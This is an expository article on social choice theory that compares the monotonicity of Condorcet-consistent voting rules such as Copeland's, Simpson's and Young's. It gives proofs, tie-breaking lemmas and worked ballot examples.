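# Monotonicity of Condorcet-consistent voting rules: Copeland, Simpson, Young, Dodgson, Fishburn and Black compared

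## What Condorcet consistency and monotonicity require

A voting rule takes ballots and returns a winner, or several if candidates tie. With only two candidates, majority rule has a strong claim to be the right one. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two candidates and an odd number of voters, it is the only rule that always returns a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and never makes the winner lose for gaining a vote. William Zwicker presents the theorem in his chapter of the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice* by Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), and says it has no fully satisfactory counterpart for three or more candidates.

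With more than two candidates, theorists treat two parts of May's account as separate requirements. Condorcet consistency extends the idea of a majority winner by requiring a rule to elect any candidate who would win a two-way majority vote against each of the others. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet took this position in 1785. Monotonicity keeps May's last condition, that a winner who moves up on some ballots, while nothing else changes, must still win. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, is monotone but can fail to elect a candidate who would beat every rival head to head. Whether a Condorcet-consistent rule is also monotone depends on the rule, and sometimes on how it breaks ties.

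### Head-to-head counts and the Condorcet winner

Suppose n voters each rank all m candidates from best to worst, with no ties. The ballot ABC ranks A first, B second and C last. For two candidates x and y, let C(x,y) be the number of voters who rank x above y, so C(x,y) + C(y,x) = n. Candidate x beats y if C(x,y) is greater than C(y,x). The two tie if the counts are equal, which can happen only when n is even. Some authors use the margin C(x,y) − C(y,x) instead. For a fixed n, the margin and the count determine each other, since C(x,y) is half the sum of n and the margin.

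A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate. There can be at most one, because two would each have to beat the other. A weak Condorcet winner beats or ties every other candidate, and there can be several, all tying with one another.

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner, and no one else, whenever there is one. This definition does not cover weak Condorcet winners. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) uses the term weak-Condorcet extension for rules that return exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever any exist, and it notes that Young's rule meets this stronger requirement while Dodgson's does not. Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses, does not meet it either. Brams and Fishburn (2002) show this in *Voting Procedures* with four ballots: xyabc, xybac, cbaxy and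 yacbx. Candidate x beats y by 3 to 1 and ties with a, b and c, so x is the only weak Condorcet winner, with a score of 1. Candidate y loses to x but beats a, b and c by 3 to 1 each, for a score of 2, so Copeland's rule elects y.

### The three-voter cycle

Elections fairly often have no Condorcet winner. A tie can cause this, as when two voters cast the ballots ab and ba. Without ties, the cause is a cycle, and the smallest cycle has three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab. Two of them (abc and cab) rank a above b, two (abc and bca) rank b above c, and two (bca and cab) rank c above a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Condorcet consistency does not restrict the outcome when there is no Condorcet winner, so each rule needs its own way to choose the outcome.

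Brams and Fishburn describe Condorcet as unclear about how to proceed in such cases, but *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) finds an unambiguous proposal in his text for three candidates, which is to set aside the smallest of the three majorities and follow the other two. Many modern rules, including Simpson's and Dodgson's, agree with this proposal for three candidates. It does not settle the three-ballot example above, because the majorities there are all the same size. For four or more candidates, Condorcet left only a vague outline, and later authors have catalogued dozens of ways to complete it.

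No rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike can pick a single winner from those ballots. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a turns abc into bca, bca into cab, and cab into abc, so the same three ballots come back. If a wins, then b must win too, and by the same reasoning so must c. Zwicker's chapter gives the general form of this result, due to Hervé Moulin. If some whole number from 2 to m divides the number of voters, no rule that treats voters alike and candidates alike can always return a single winner and never elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below the same other candidate.

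### Winning sets and two ways to break ties

For this reason theorists usually define a rule in two stages. A set-valued rule F assigns a non-empty winning set F(P) to each collection of ballots P. If the election needs one winner, a tie-breaking method then chooses from that set. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2022), in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules*, describe the two classical methods. Fixed-order tie-breaking elects the member of F(P) that ranks highest in a predetermined order of the candidates. This treats all voters equally but favours some candidates. The other method uses one designated voter's ballot as the order, which treats the candidates equally but gives that voter extra weight.

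Real elections break ties both by fixed criteria and by chance. Zwicker mentions that the French electoral code settles ties in favour of the older candidate, and that a coin toss settled a 2013 mayoral election in San Teodoro, Philippines.

### Monotonicity, with and without ties

A voter lifts candidate x by moving x up past one or more candidates on the ballot without changing the order of the others. A single-winner or set-valued rule is monotone if, whenever x wins and some voters lift x, x still wins. Under a set-valued rule, x wins if it belongs to the winning set.

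Some rules in public use violate monotonicity. Under a plurality run-off, the two candidates with the most first places go to a second round, which a majority decides. Zwicker gives an example with 17 voters: 6 vote abc, 4 vote bca, 5 vote cab and 2 vote bac. Candidates a and b have six first places each and c has five, so c drops out, and a then defeats b by 11 to 6. If the two bac voters move a to the top, a has eight first places, c has five and b has four, so b drops out instead. The four bca voters then support c, and a loses to c by 9 to 8 despite having gained two first places.

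When ties are broken by a fixed order, a candidate can lose by gaining support even if the set-valued rule is monotonic. Suppose that x is the only winner, some voters lift x, and the winning set becomes {x, y}. Set-valued monotonicity holds, since x is still in the set. But if the fixed order puts y ahead of x, x loses to y because x gained support. The no-new-winners property excludes this by requiring that moving a winner up never adds a candidate to the winning set. Bezalel Peleg proposed in 1981 that monotonicity for set-valued rules should include this second requirement. Many authors leave it out. Treating the two requirements separately shows which of them a given rule lacks.

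*If a set-valued rule F is monotone and has the no-new-winners property, then F with ties broken in a fixed order is a monotone single-winner rule.* To prove this, suppose that x wins on the ballots P after tie-breaking, and let P′ be the ballots after some voters lift x.

1. Since F is monotone, x belongs to F(P′).
2. Since no new winner has entered, every other member y of F(P′) was already in F(P).
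3. The tie-breaking order chose x from F(P), so it places x ahead of every such y.
4. Hence x stands highest in F(P′) and wins again.

The proof also works when one voter's ballot breaks ties. If that voter lifts x, the tie-breaking order changes only by moving x up, so x stays ahead of every y in step 3.

Conversely, if fixed-order tie-breaking is monotone for every possible order, then lifting a winner x can neither remove x from the winning set nor add a new candidate to it. If a lift could remove x, then under an order with x first, x would win before the lift and lose after it. If a lift could add a new candidate y, the same would happen under an order with y first and x second. So a set-valued rule that is monotone but lacks the no-new-winners property violates monotonicity for at least one tie-breaking order, although it may satisfy it for others.

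Many rules give each candidate a score and elect those with the highest. Zwicker notes that such a rule is monotone, and remains so under fixed-order tie-breaking, if lifting x never lowers x's score and never raises anyone else's. Let s and s′ be the scores before and after the lift. If x is a winner before the lift and y is any rival, then s′(x) ≥ s(x) ≥ s(y) ≥ s′(y), so x is still a winner. If y is also a winner after the lift, then s′(y) = s′(x), so all four scores are equal and y was already a winner. The lift therefore keeps x a winner and adds no new winners, so the tie-breaking lemma applies.

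### One step changes one contest

Any lift is a sequence of steps that each move x up one place on one ballot. If y is immediately above x on a ballot and the voter swaps them, C(x,y) rises by one and C(y,x) falls by one. No other contest changes, because every other pair of candidates keeps its order on that ballot.

It is enough to check monotonicity for one such step, because if x is still a winner after each step, x is a winner at the end. Likewise, if no step adds a winner, the whole sequence adds none. Each step changes one contest, shifting its margin by two votes in favour of x. With an odd number of voters, this can turn a one-vote defeat into a one-vote victory. With an even number, going from defeat to victory takes at least two steps, with a tie in between.

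Suppose that a Condorcet-consistent rule elects x alone and some voters then lift x. If there was a Condorcet winner beforehand, it was x, and x still beats everyone because its counts cannot have fallen. If there was none, no rival y can have become one, since the contests between y and the other rivals are unchanged and y has gained nothing against x. After the lift, then, either x is the Condorcet winner or there is none. Condorcet consistency therefore never forces a violation of monotonicity, and any violation must come from how a rule chooses when there is no Condorcet winner.

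### The 19-ballot example

The rules can be compared using one set of ballots, in which nineteen voters rank five candidates. Rob LeGrand took the ballots from Hannu Nurmi's book *Comparing Voting Systems* for a mailing-list message about whether Dodgson's rule is monotonic.

| Voters | Original ballot | Changed ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ABCDE | ABCDE |
| 2 | BADEC | ABDEC |
| 4 | BEDAC | BEDAC |
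| 8 | DACEB | DACEB |

We test what happens when the two BADEC voters move A above B. The table below gives the head-to-head counts before this change. Each entry is the number of voters who rank the row candidate above the column candidate.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 13 | 19 | 7 | 15 |
| **B** | 6 | – | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| **C** | 0 | 8 | – | 5 | 13 |
| **D** | 12 | 8 | 14 | – | 15 |
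| **E** | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 | – |

For instance, the entry for A against B is 13, the sum of the five ABCDE ballots and the eight DACEB ballots. The other six voters put B first.

In the table, a candidate beats another with at least 10 of the 19 votes. A beats B by 13 to 6, B beats D by 11 to 8, and D beats A by 12 to 7, which repeats the three-voter cycle with majorities of unequal size. A, B and D each beat both C and E, and C beats E by 13 to 6. Nobody beats all four rivals, so there is no Condorcet winner. Because 19 is a prime number larger than five, Moulin's obstacle does not apply here, and any tie on these ballots comes from the rule that produces it.

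The change moves A up one place, past B, on each of the two BADEC ballots. The count for A against B rises from 13 to 15, and the count for B against A falls from 6 to 4. The other 18 entries stay the same. A still loses to D by 12 to 7, so there is still no Condorcet winner, and every pairwise contest has the same result as before. Monotonicity requires a rule that has A among its winners on the original ballots to keep A after the change. A rule that doesn't elect A on the original ballots passes this test automatically, so passing doesn't prove that the rule is monotone.

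### The six rules and Fishburn's survey

Peter Fishburn's 1977 paper *Condorcet Social Choice Functions* is the common reference for these rules. It compares nine Condorcet-consistent rules on a list of desirable properties. Arribillaga and colleagues cite it as their source for the six rules below. The last column groups the rules by how much information they need, following Fishburn's classification as Brams and Fishburn apply it.

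| Rule | Whom it elects | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | the candidate with the most head-to-head wins minus losses | who beats whom |
| Simpson | the candidate whose lowest count C(x,y) against any rival is highest | head-to-head counts |
| Young | the candidate who is a weak Condorcet winner within the largest group of voters | full ballots |
| Dodgson | the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbours on ballots to beat or tie every rival | full ballots |
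| Fishburn | any x for whom there is no y such that all who beat y also beat x, and someone beats x but not y | who beats whom |
| Black | the Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise the candidate with the most Borda points (m−1 for a first place, m−2 for a second, down to 0) | head-to-head counts |

The information column matters for the proofs. For Copeland's, Simpson's, Fishburn's and Black's rules, a single step can affect the result only through the one contest it changes, so the proof needs only the table of counts. Young's and Dodgson's rules also depend on which candidates appear together on which ballots, so the same step needs closer analysis.

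Brams and Fishburn summarise the 1977 results by saying that every rule in the comparison is monotonic except Dodgson's and Nanson's. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates candidates with low Borda scores. Their summary covers the set-valued rules, before any tie-breaking, and the versions of Dodgson's and Young's rules defined by a limit in which each ballot is copied more and more times. Overall, Fishburn concluded in 1977 that his own rule appeared to have an advantage over the others. *On the Fishburn social choice function*, a later note, reached the same conclusion using different properties and more rules.

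### Other properties called "monotone"

Authors use "monotone" for several conditions, so results that seem to conflict may concern different ones. Arribillaga and colleagues state that the single-winner versions of all six rules, including Dodgson's, are monotone with either kind of tie-breaking. Brams and Fishburn state that Dodgson's rule is not monotone. These claims are compatible because Arribillaga and colleagues use "monotone" for the reordering condition, which limits what can happen when a voter rearranges only the candidates above the winner.

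The chapter in Brandt and colleagues lists Maskin monotonicity, down monotonicity, one-way monotonicity and half-way monotonicity, along with participation, which concerns extra voters. Woodall's *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules* (1997) distinguishes nine forms: mono-raise, mono-raise-delete, mono-raise-random, mono-append, mono-sub-plump, mono-sub-top, mono-add-plump, mono-add-top and mono-remove-bottom.

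Of Woodall's nine properties, mono-raise is the closest to monotonicity as defined above, but it treats ties as lotteries and requires that raising a candidate not reduce that candidate's chance of election. If x is the sole winner and raising x changes the winning set to {x, y}, the chance of x drops from 1 to 1/2, so mono-raise fails although set-valued monotonicity holds. A monotonic rule that also has the no-new-winners property satisfies mono-raise, because raising a winner x keeps x in the winning set and adds no one to it, so an equal lottery gives x at least the old chance. *Monotonicity properties and their adaptation to irresolute social choice rules* (Sanver and Zwicker, 2012) examines how to restate such properties for rules that allow ties.

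## Copeland's and Simpson's rules: proofs from head-to-head counts

Copeland's rule and Simpson's rule each turn the table of head-to-head counts into one number per candidate and elect the candidate with the highest number. We can therefore prove both rules monotone in a few lines with the score argument from the previous section. The rules can still disagree about who should win, because Copeland's number depends only on who won each contest, while Simpson's depends on how badly the candidate did in their worst contest.

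### Copeland's score

A candidate's Copeland score is the number of head-to-head contests the candidate wins minus the number the candidate loses:

Copeland(x) = (number of y with C(x,y) > C(y,x)) − (number of y with C(y,x) > C(x,y)).

With m candidates, the scores run from −(m−1) to m−1. They sum to zero, since every win for one candidate is a loss for another.

The rule is named after Copeland, who proposed it in 1951, but the idea is about seven centuries older. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, trace it to Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic and philosopher born in 1232, who wanted a good way of choosing abbesses, abbots and bishops. Llull gave a candidate one point for each contest won or tied. Modern authors mostly give half a point for a tie, and some give nothing. To cover all these versions, the paper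 defines a family of rules in which a win earns 1 point, a loss earns 0 and a tie earns α, for a fixed α between 0 and 1.

The version with α = 1/2 always elects the same candidates as scoring by wins minus losses. If x wins w contests, ties t and loses l, then w + t + l = m − 1, and so 2(w + t/2) − (m − 1) = w − l. Doubling every score and subtracting the same constant does not change the order of the candidates.

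The value of α matters only when a contest ties, which requires an even number of voters. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) notes that Llull's version and the half-point version can elect different candidates from the same ballots. For example, if two voters vote abc and cab, then a beats b by 2 to 0 and the other two contests tie. With half a point for a tie, a scores 1.5, c scores 1 and b scores 0.5, so a wins alone. Under Llull's version, a and c both score 2 and share the win.

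In Llull's version a candidate misses a point only by losing a contest, so the winners are the candidates with the fewest defeats. A weak Condorcet winner has no defeats, so whenever weak Condorcet winners exist, Llull's version elects exactly those candidates. The usual version does not always do so. On the four ballots of Brams and Fishburn, Copeland's rule elects y instead of the weak Condorcet winner x, while Llull's version gives x 4 points and y 3. From here on, "Copeland's rule" means wins minus losses.

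Copeland's rule is Condorcet-consistent. A Condorcet winner wins all m − 1 contests and scores m − 1. Every other candidate loses to the Condorcet winner, so its best possible record is m − 2 wins and one loss, a score of m − 3. For the other values of α, the Condorcet winner still scores m − 1 and every other candidate scores at most m − 2.

### Simpson's score

A candidate's Simpson score is the candidate's smallest count against any rival:

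Simpson(x) = the minimum of C(x,y) over all y other than x.

The candidate with the highest score wins. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, call the rule maximin, because it maximises a minimum, and mention the alternative names minimax, because it minimises the worst loss, and Simpson-Kramer. Simpson and Kramer proposed the rule separately, in 1969 and 1977 according to Darlington (2016) in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*.

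Some definitions use the smallest margin instead of the smallest count, which puts the candidates in the same order when every ballot ranks every candidate. Woodall notes that the two orders can differ when voters may leave candidates off their ballots, because the number of voters who express a preference can then vary between pairs.

Simpson's rule is also Condorcet-consistent. If x is a Condorcet winner, more than half of the n voters rank x above each rival, so x's score, which is its smallest head-to-head count, is above n/2. Any other candidate y has a count below n/2 against x, so y scores below n/2. Similarly, a weak Condorcet winner scores at least n/2, and a candidate who has lost any contest scores less than n/2, so Simpson's rule returns exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any.

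### Why lifting a winner cannot hurt

We need to check only a single step, in which x passes y on one ballot and no contest changes except the one between x and y.

*Copeland's rule is monotone and has the no-new-winners property.*

1. Only the contest between x and y can have a new result, and the result can only move in x's favour.
2. If n is odd, the only possible change is from a one-vote defeat for x to a one-vote victory. Then x's score rises by two and y's falls by two.
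3. If n is even, a two-vote defeat for x can become a tie, or a tie can become a two-vote victory. In either case x's score rises by one and y's falls by one.
4. If the result stays the same, so do both scores.
5. A third candidate z took no part in the changed contest, so z's score is the same as before.

So x's score cannot fall and no rival's can rise, and both properties follow by the score argument from the previous section. The same proof covers every α between 0 and 1, because x's points from this contest can only rise, from 0 to α to 1, and y's can only fall.

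*Simpson's rule is monotone and has the no-new-winners property.*

1. The step raises one of x's counts by one and leaves the rest alone, so the smallest of them cannot fall. It rises only if y was x's single worst opponent.
2. The step lowers one of y's counts by one, so the smallest of them cannot rise. It falls only if x was already y's worst opponent, or level with the worst.
3. A third candidate z has the same counts as before against everyone, including x and y, and so the same score.

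Again x's score cannot fall and no rival's can rise.

By the tie-breaking lemma, both rules remain monotone when a fixed order of the candidates or one designated voter's ballot breaks ties. In his chapter for Brandt and colleagues, Zwicker also finds both rules monotone under fixed orders and under Peleg's stricter definition.

The proof for Simpson's rule also covers leximin, a refinement with fewer ties that Brandt, Dong and Peters discuss. Leximin elects the candidate with the best worst margin and breaks ties by second-worst margin, then third-worst, and so on. With three candidates, this is equivalent to breaking Simpson ties by Borda points. Under leximin, a candidate's score is a list of margins sorted from worst to best, but the argument requires only that scores can be ranked. Improving one of x's margins cannot lower x's list in the ranking, and worsening one of y's margins cannot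 raise y's list. Leximin is therefore monotone and has the no-new-winners property too.

### Both rules on the 19 ballots

The table gives the scores in the 19-ballot example, with each candidate's worst opponent in brackets. "Before" and "after" refer to the two BADEC voters moving A above B.

| | Won | Lost | Copeland, before and after | Simpson, before | Simpson, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
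| **A** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 (D) | 7 (D) |
| **B** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 (A) | 4 (A) |
| **C** | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0 (A) | 0 (A) |
| **D** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 (B) | 8 (B) |
| **E** | 0 | 4 | −4 | 4 (A, D) | 4 (A, D) |

Copeland's rule ties A, B and D before and after the change, because A's win over B goes from 13–6 to 15–4 but still counts as one win. Simpson's rule elects D both times. A gains two votes only against B, whom it was already beating, so its worst result, 7 votes against D, stays the same. Only B's Simpson score changes.

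This tests the monotonicity of Copeland's rule in one case, since A wins before the change and must still win after it. Simpson's rule passes automatically because A was not a winner before the change.

The Copeland tie also illustrates both ways of breaking ties. If ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, A wins on both the original and the changed ballots. If one of the two BADEC voters breaks ties, B wins on the original ballots, and A wins once that voter's ballot changes to ABDEC. Moving up does not hurt A under either method.

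A different change to the original ballots separates the rules more clearly. Four voters cast BEDAC. Suppose some of them swap D and A, which raises A's count against D in the only contest A is losing.

| BEDAC voters who swap | A against D | Copeland's rule elects | Simpson's rule elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7–12 | A, B, D | D |
| 1 | 8–11 | A, B, D | A, D |
| 2 | 9–10 | A, B, D | A |
| 3 | 10–9 | A | A |

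After three swaps A is the Condorcet winner, so both rules must elect A alone. Under Simpson's rule, A ties with D during these swaps and then overtakes D. The Copeland scores stay at 2 each until the third swap turns a defeat for A into a victory.

### Ties and the size of majorities

In a large election it can take many voters to break a Copeland tie. Zwicker's chapter has an example with 304 ballots: 102 abc, 101 bca, 100 cab and 1 cba. Here a beats b by 202 to 102, b beats c by 203 to 101, and c beats a by 202 to 102, so each candidate has one win and one loss and all three tie. A single voter can shift a margin by at most two, and the smallest margin is 100, so no group of fewer than 50 voters can change the outcome. If 50 of the cab voters move a above c, the contest between a and c becomes a tie and a wins the election alone.

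Simpson's rule also ties on these ballots, but only between a and b, which score 102 each against 101 for c. If one cab voter moves a above c, a's score rises to 103 and a wins. Leximin elects b without any change to the ballots, because a and b have the same worst margin, −100, but b's other margin is 102 and a's is 100.

For two candidates, majority rule satisfies *positive responsiveness*, a stronger property than monotonicity: if x is among the winners and gains a vote, x becomes the sole winner. Copeland's and Simpson's rules both lose this property with three candidates. Take the ballots xzy, xzy, zyx and zxy. Candidates x and z tie 2–2 with each other and both beat y, so they share the win under either rule. If the zyx voter moves x above y, x's win over y grows from 3–1 to 4–0, but x and z remain tied. Extra votes raise a winner's Simpson score whenever they fall in that winner's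 single worst contest, but they raise its Copeland score only when they change the result of a contest.

Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, measured how much this matters by calculating the probability of a tie in large electorates. If each voter independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely, the probability of a tie under Simpson's rule falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. An electorate four times as large therefore has about half the chance of a tie. Under Copeland's rule the probability does not generally fall towards zero. As the examples above show, a Simpson tie requires two counts to be exactly equal, which becomes less likely as the counts spread out. A Copeland tie requires only a suitable pattern of wins and losses, such as a three-way cycle at the top, and when votes are random the probability of such a cycle does not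 fall to zero as the electorate grows.

Random ballots of this kind are a poor model of real voters, as Xia acknowledges, and they make Copeland's rule look worse than it does in practice. In PrefLib's real-world rankings, only 2.6% of elections ended in a tie under Copeland's rule, compared with 1.6% under the Borda count. Copeland ties require a cycle or tied contests, and most collections of real rankings evidently have neither near the top.

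The size of majorities can also completely reverse a result. Darlington imagines a village choosing a mayor. Candidates A, B and C each want a new park on a different site, and D wants to study the question further. Of the 605 voters, 101 cast each of the ballots ABCD, DABC, BCAD, DBCA and CABD, and 100 cast DCAB.

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | 403–202 |
| B against C | 404–201 |
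| C against A | 403–202 |
| A, B or C against D | 303–302 |

A, B and C form a cycle with large majorities, and D loses to each of them by one vote. Under Copeland's rule, A, B and C tie with a score of 1 and D comes last with −3. Under Simpson's rule, D wins with a score of 302, against 202 for both A and B and 201 for C.

Darlington takes this as strong evidence for Simpson's rule. If a single voter had moved D from last place to first, D would have been the Condorcet winner, whereas any other candidate would need more than a hundred voters to change their ballots. Of the 21 voting systems in the comparison, only Simpson's, Young's and Dodgson's elect D. But D is also a *Condorcet loser*, a candidate who loses to every rival. The obvious objection to a rule that can elect such a candidate is that, for each rival, a majority of the village would rather have that rival than D.

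The force of the complaint depends on how seriously one takes a one-vote defeat. Darlington argues that many cycles are accidents of careless voting, misinformation or turnout, and that the candidate who came closest to beating everyone would probably have won without the accident. This is a good reason not to treat a 303–302 result as settled, but it is weaker in the village, where the cycle comes from a real three-way disagreement about the park. Darlington favours Simpson's rule there too. Copeland's rule counts a defeat by one vote as much as a defeat by two hundred, which is hard to defend whether the cycle is accidental or reflects real disagreement.

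### Simpson's winner needs the fewest added voters

Two extra voters who put D first would also have made D the Condorcet winner in the village. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2018) prove in *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* that the Simpson winner is always the candidate who needs the fewest added voters to become the Condorcet winner.

*If x is not already the Condorcet winner among n voters, the smallest number of added ballots that makes x the Condorcet winner is n − 2·Simpson(x) + 1.*

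1. Suppose that k new voters join, all ranking x first. Against a rival y, x now has C(x,y) + k votes and y still has n − C(x,y).
2. So x beats y if k is greater than n − 2C(x,y).
3. The hardest rival to beat is the one against whom x's count is smallest. That count is x's Simpson score, so k has to be greater than n − 2·Simpson(x), and the smallest such whole number is n − 2·Simpson(x) + 1.
4. Other kinds of ballot cannot do the job with fewer voters, because no ballot can add more than one vote to x's count against a rival.

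A higher Simpson score means a smaller number of added voters, so the two ways of ranking the candidates pick the same winner. (A candidate who is already the Condorcet winner needs none, a weak Condorcet winner with at least one tied contest needs one, and everyone else needs at least two.)

In the 19-ballot example, D needs 19 − 16 + 1 = 4 new voters, A needs 6, B needs 8, E needs 12 and C needs 20. After the two BADEC voters move A above B, B needs 12 and the other numbers stay the same. In the village, D needs 2, A and B need 202 each, and C needs 204.

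By the formula, a swap that raises x's Simpson score by one reduces the number of new voters x needs by two. So if one opponent does better against x than every other opponent does, a voter who moves x up past that opponent helps x as much as two new voters who rank x first. This is why one changed ballot, or two new ones, would have been enough for D in the village.

The result is the same if voters can also be removed. Removing a ballot improves x's margin over any given rival by at most one vote, and reduces it over every rival that the ballot ranked below x. Adding a ballot with x on top improves x's margin over every rival by one. Elkind and colleagues use this to show that any mixture of additions and removals that makes x the Condorcet winner can be replaced by the same number of additions. Simpson's rule therefore also elects the candidate who needs the fewest ballots added or removed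 in total.

New voters who rank x first all have the same effect on x's contests, however they order the other candidates, so the head-to-head counts are enough to work out how many x needs. When voters are removed instead, the choice of ballots matters, because removing one may help x against one rival and hurt x against another. Elkind and colleagues give this as the reason why a Simpson winner is easy to find, while finding a winner under Young's rule, which counts only removals, is computationally hard.

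## Young's rule: removing voters

Simpson's rule elects the candidate who needs the fewest extra voters to become the Condorcet winner. Young's rule, which H. Peyton Young proposed in *Extending Condorcet's Rule* (1977), leaves voters out instead. As Elkind and colleagues describe his reasoning, Young treated an election as a pattern-recognition problem in which the pattern is a clear majority choice. If the whole electorate has no such choice, the majority principle suggests looking for the largest part of the electorate that does. The rule uses these groups only to compare the candidates, so nobody loses a vote.

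### The Young score

A candidate's Young score is the size of the largest group of voters within which that candidate is a weak Condorcet winner:

Young(x) = the largest size of a group in which, for every rival y, at least half of the members rank x above y.

The candidate with the highest score wins. An empty group of voters is allowed, so every candidate scores at least 0. Some authors use an equivalent rule that elects the candidate with the fewest voters left out, n − Young(x).

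A candidate scores n exactly when it is a weak Condorcet winner in the whole electorate. Young's rule therefore elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any, so it is Condorcet-consistent.

The choice of voters to remove matters, as the chapter on Young's rule in Brandt and colleagues shows with six ballots: abcd, abcd, abdc, cadb, dbac and dbca. Candidate b loses to a by 2 to 4 and ties with d, so at least two voters must be removed for b to tie with a. Removing both abcd voters produces that tie, but b then loses to d by 1 to 3. Removing one abcd voter and the cadb voter makes b tie with both a and d at 2–2 and beat c by 4 to 0. Four voters remain, so b's score is 4.

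### Weak or strict winners

A strict version of the rule requires the candidate to be a Condorcet winner within the group, meaning that more than half of the members, not just half, rank the candidate above each rival. According to the same chapter, Young's own definition was the weak one. Arribillaga and colleagues and *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* also use it. Elkind and colleagues use the strict version, as do *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* (Rothe, Spakowski and Vogel, 2001) and *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026). The handbook chapter calls the strict version StrongYoung and warns that some papers call it Young's rule without mentioning the difference.

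Under the strict version, some candidates are not the Condorcet winner in any group of voters, for example one whom every voter ranks last. Elkind and colleagues give such a candidate an infinite number of removals, and Durand sets the number at n + 1. Either way the candidate cannot win, because any candidate ranked first on some ballot is the Condorcet winner in the group containing only that voter, and so needs at most n − 1 removals.

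The two versions can elect different candidates. Suppose two voters cast the ballots bxa and axb. All three contests are ties, so a, b and x are weak Condorcet winners and all win under the weak version. Under the strict version, a and b each score 1, because each beats every other candidate when only the voter who ranks it first remains. Candidate x is first on neither ballot and only ties when both voters are present, so no group makes x a strict Condorcet winner, and only a and b win. From here on, "Young's rule" means the weak version.

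### How the score relates to Simpson's

The Young score of x is at most twice its Simpson score. In any group of voters where x loses no pairwise contest, at least half of the members rank x above x's worst opponent, and only Simpson(x) voters in the whole electorate do so.

With three candidates, this limit is exact for every candidate who is not a weak Condorcet winner. Suppose x has rivals a and b, and its worst result is a loss to a.

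1. Put into the group every voter who ranks x above a. Then add the same number of voters who rank a above x, starting with those who also rank x above b.
2. The contest between x and a is now a tie.
3. Suppose q members of the first half rank b above x. Since x does no better against a than against b, at least q voters rank a above x and x above b, and the second half includes at least q of them.
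4. These make up for the q votes that x lacks against b in the first half, so at least half of the group ranks x above b.

With three candidates, Young's and Simpson's rules therefore always elect the same winners. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* lists Young's rule among those that agree with Condorcet's own proposal for three candidates.

With four candidates the two rules can differ, and the table of head-to-head counts no longer determines the Young scores. Compare two elections with three voters each:

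| | Ballots | Young scores | Young's rule elects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First election | abxc, bcxa, caxb | a, b, c: 2; x: 0 | a, b, c |
| Second election | xabc, bcax, cabx | a, b, c, x: 2 | a, b, c, x |

In both elections a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1, and x loses to each of them by 1 to 2. Simpson's rule ties all four candidates in both elections, since each has a smallest count of 1. In the second election, x's three votes against rivals all come from the voter who cast xabc, so x ties every rival in a group of that voter and either of the others. In the first election, x's three votes come from three different voters. Any two of these voters both rank some candidate above x, so x loses to at least one rival in every group of two, and also in every group of one or three.

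### Why lifting a winner cannot hurt

The counts are not enough, so the proof has to track individual voters. A group here means a set of voters, so when some of its members lift x, it still contains the same people, but some of their ballots have changed.

*Young's rule is monotone and has the no-new-winners property.*

1. Take the largest group that works for x before the lift. Afterwards, every member still ranks x above every candidate whom that member ranked below x before. So for each rival, at least half of the group still ranks x above that rival, and the group still works for x. Hence x's score cannot fall.
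2. Now take any group that works for a rival y after the lift. Moving x up does not change the order of y and any third candidate on any ballot.
3. If a member ranks y above x after the lift, that member also did so before it. So y had at least as much support within the group before the lift, against x and against everyone else.
4. Every group that works for y after the lift therefore already worked before it, and y's score cannot rise.

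The score argument from the first section proves both properties. By the tie-breaking lemma, Young's rule is still monotone when a fixed order of the candidates or one designated voter's ballot breaks ties. The same steps prove the strict version, with "more than half" in place of "at least half" throughout.

The proof also covers a version of Young's rule whose winners stay the same when every ballot is copied equally often. Rothe and colleagues recount that Fishburn adapted an example of Young's, with 37 voters and five candidates, to show that Young's rule itself lacks this property. Fishburn's remedy is the limit version from the first section, which divides each score by the number of copies, q. Copying all ballots after some voters lift x gives the same result as copying the ballots first and then having all copies of those voters lift x. The inequalities in the proof therefore hold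 for every q, and they still hold after dividing by q and taking the limit.

A related rule replaces voters instead of removing them, and elects the candidate who can become the Condorcet winner with the fewest replaced ballots. Earlier authors had claimed that this was Young's rule, but Elkind and colleagues showed that the two rules differ and named this one the voter replacement rule. The same proof works for it. The best replacement ballots put x first, so the question is again which voters to keep, and lifting x cannot reduce x's support among them.

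### The 19 ballots

In the 19-ballot example, every candidate's Young score is twice their Simpson score. The table shows which voters must be removed for each candidate to become a weak Condorcet winner.

| | Score before | Voters left out | Score after | Voters left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 16 | any 3 of the 11 who rank B above D | 16 | any 3 of the same 11 |
| **A** | 14 | any 5 of the 12 who rank D above A | 14 | any 5 of the same 12 |
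| **B** | 12 | any 7 of the 13 who rank A above B | 8 | any 11 of the 15 who now rank A above B |
| **E** | 8 | all 5 ABCDE, both BADEC and any 4 DACEB | 8 | the same voters |
| **C** | 0 | everyone | 0 | everyone |

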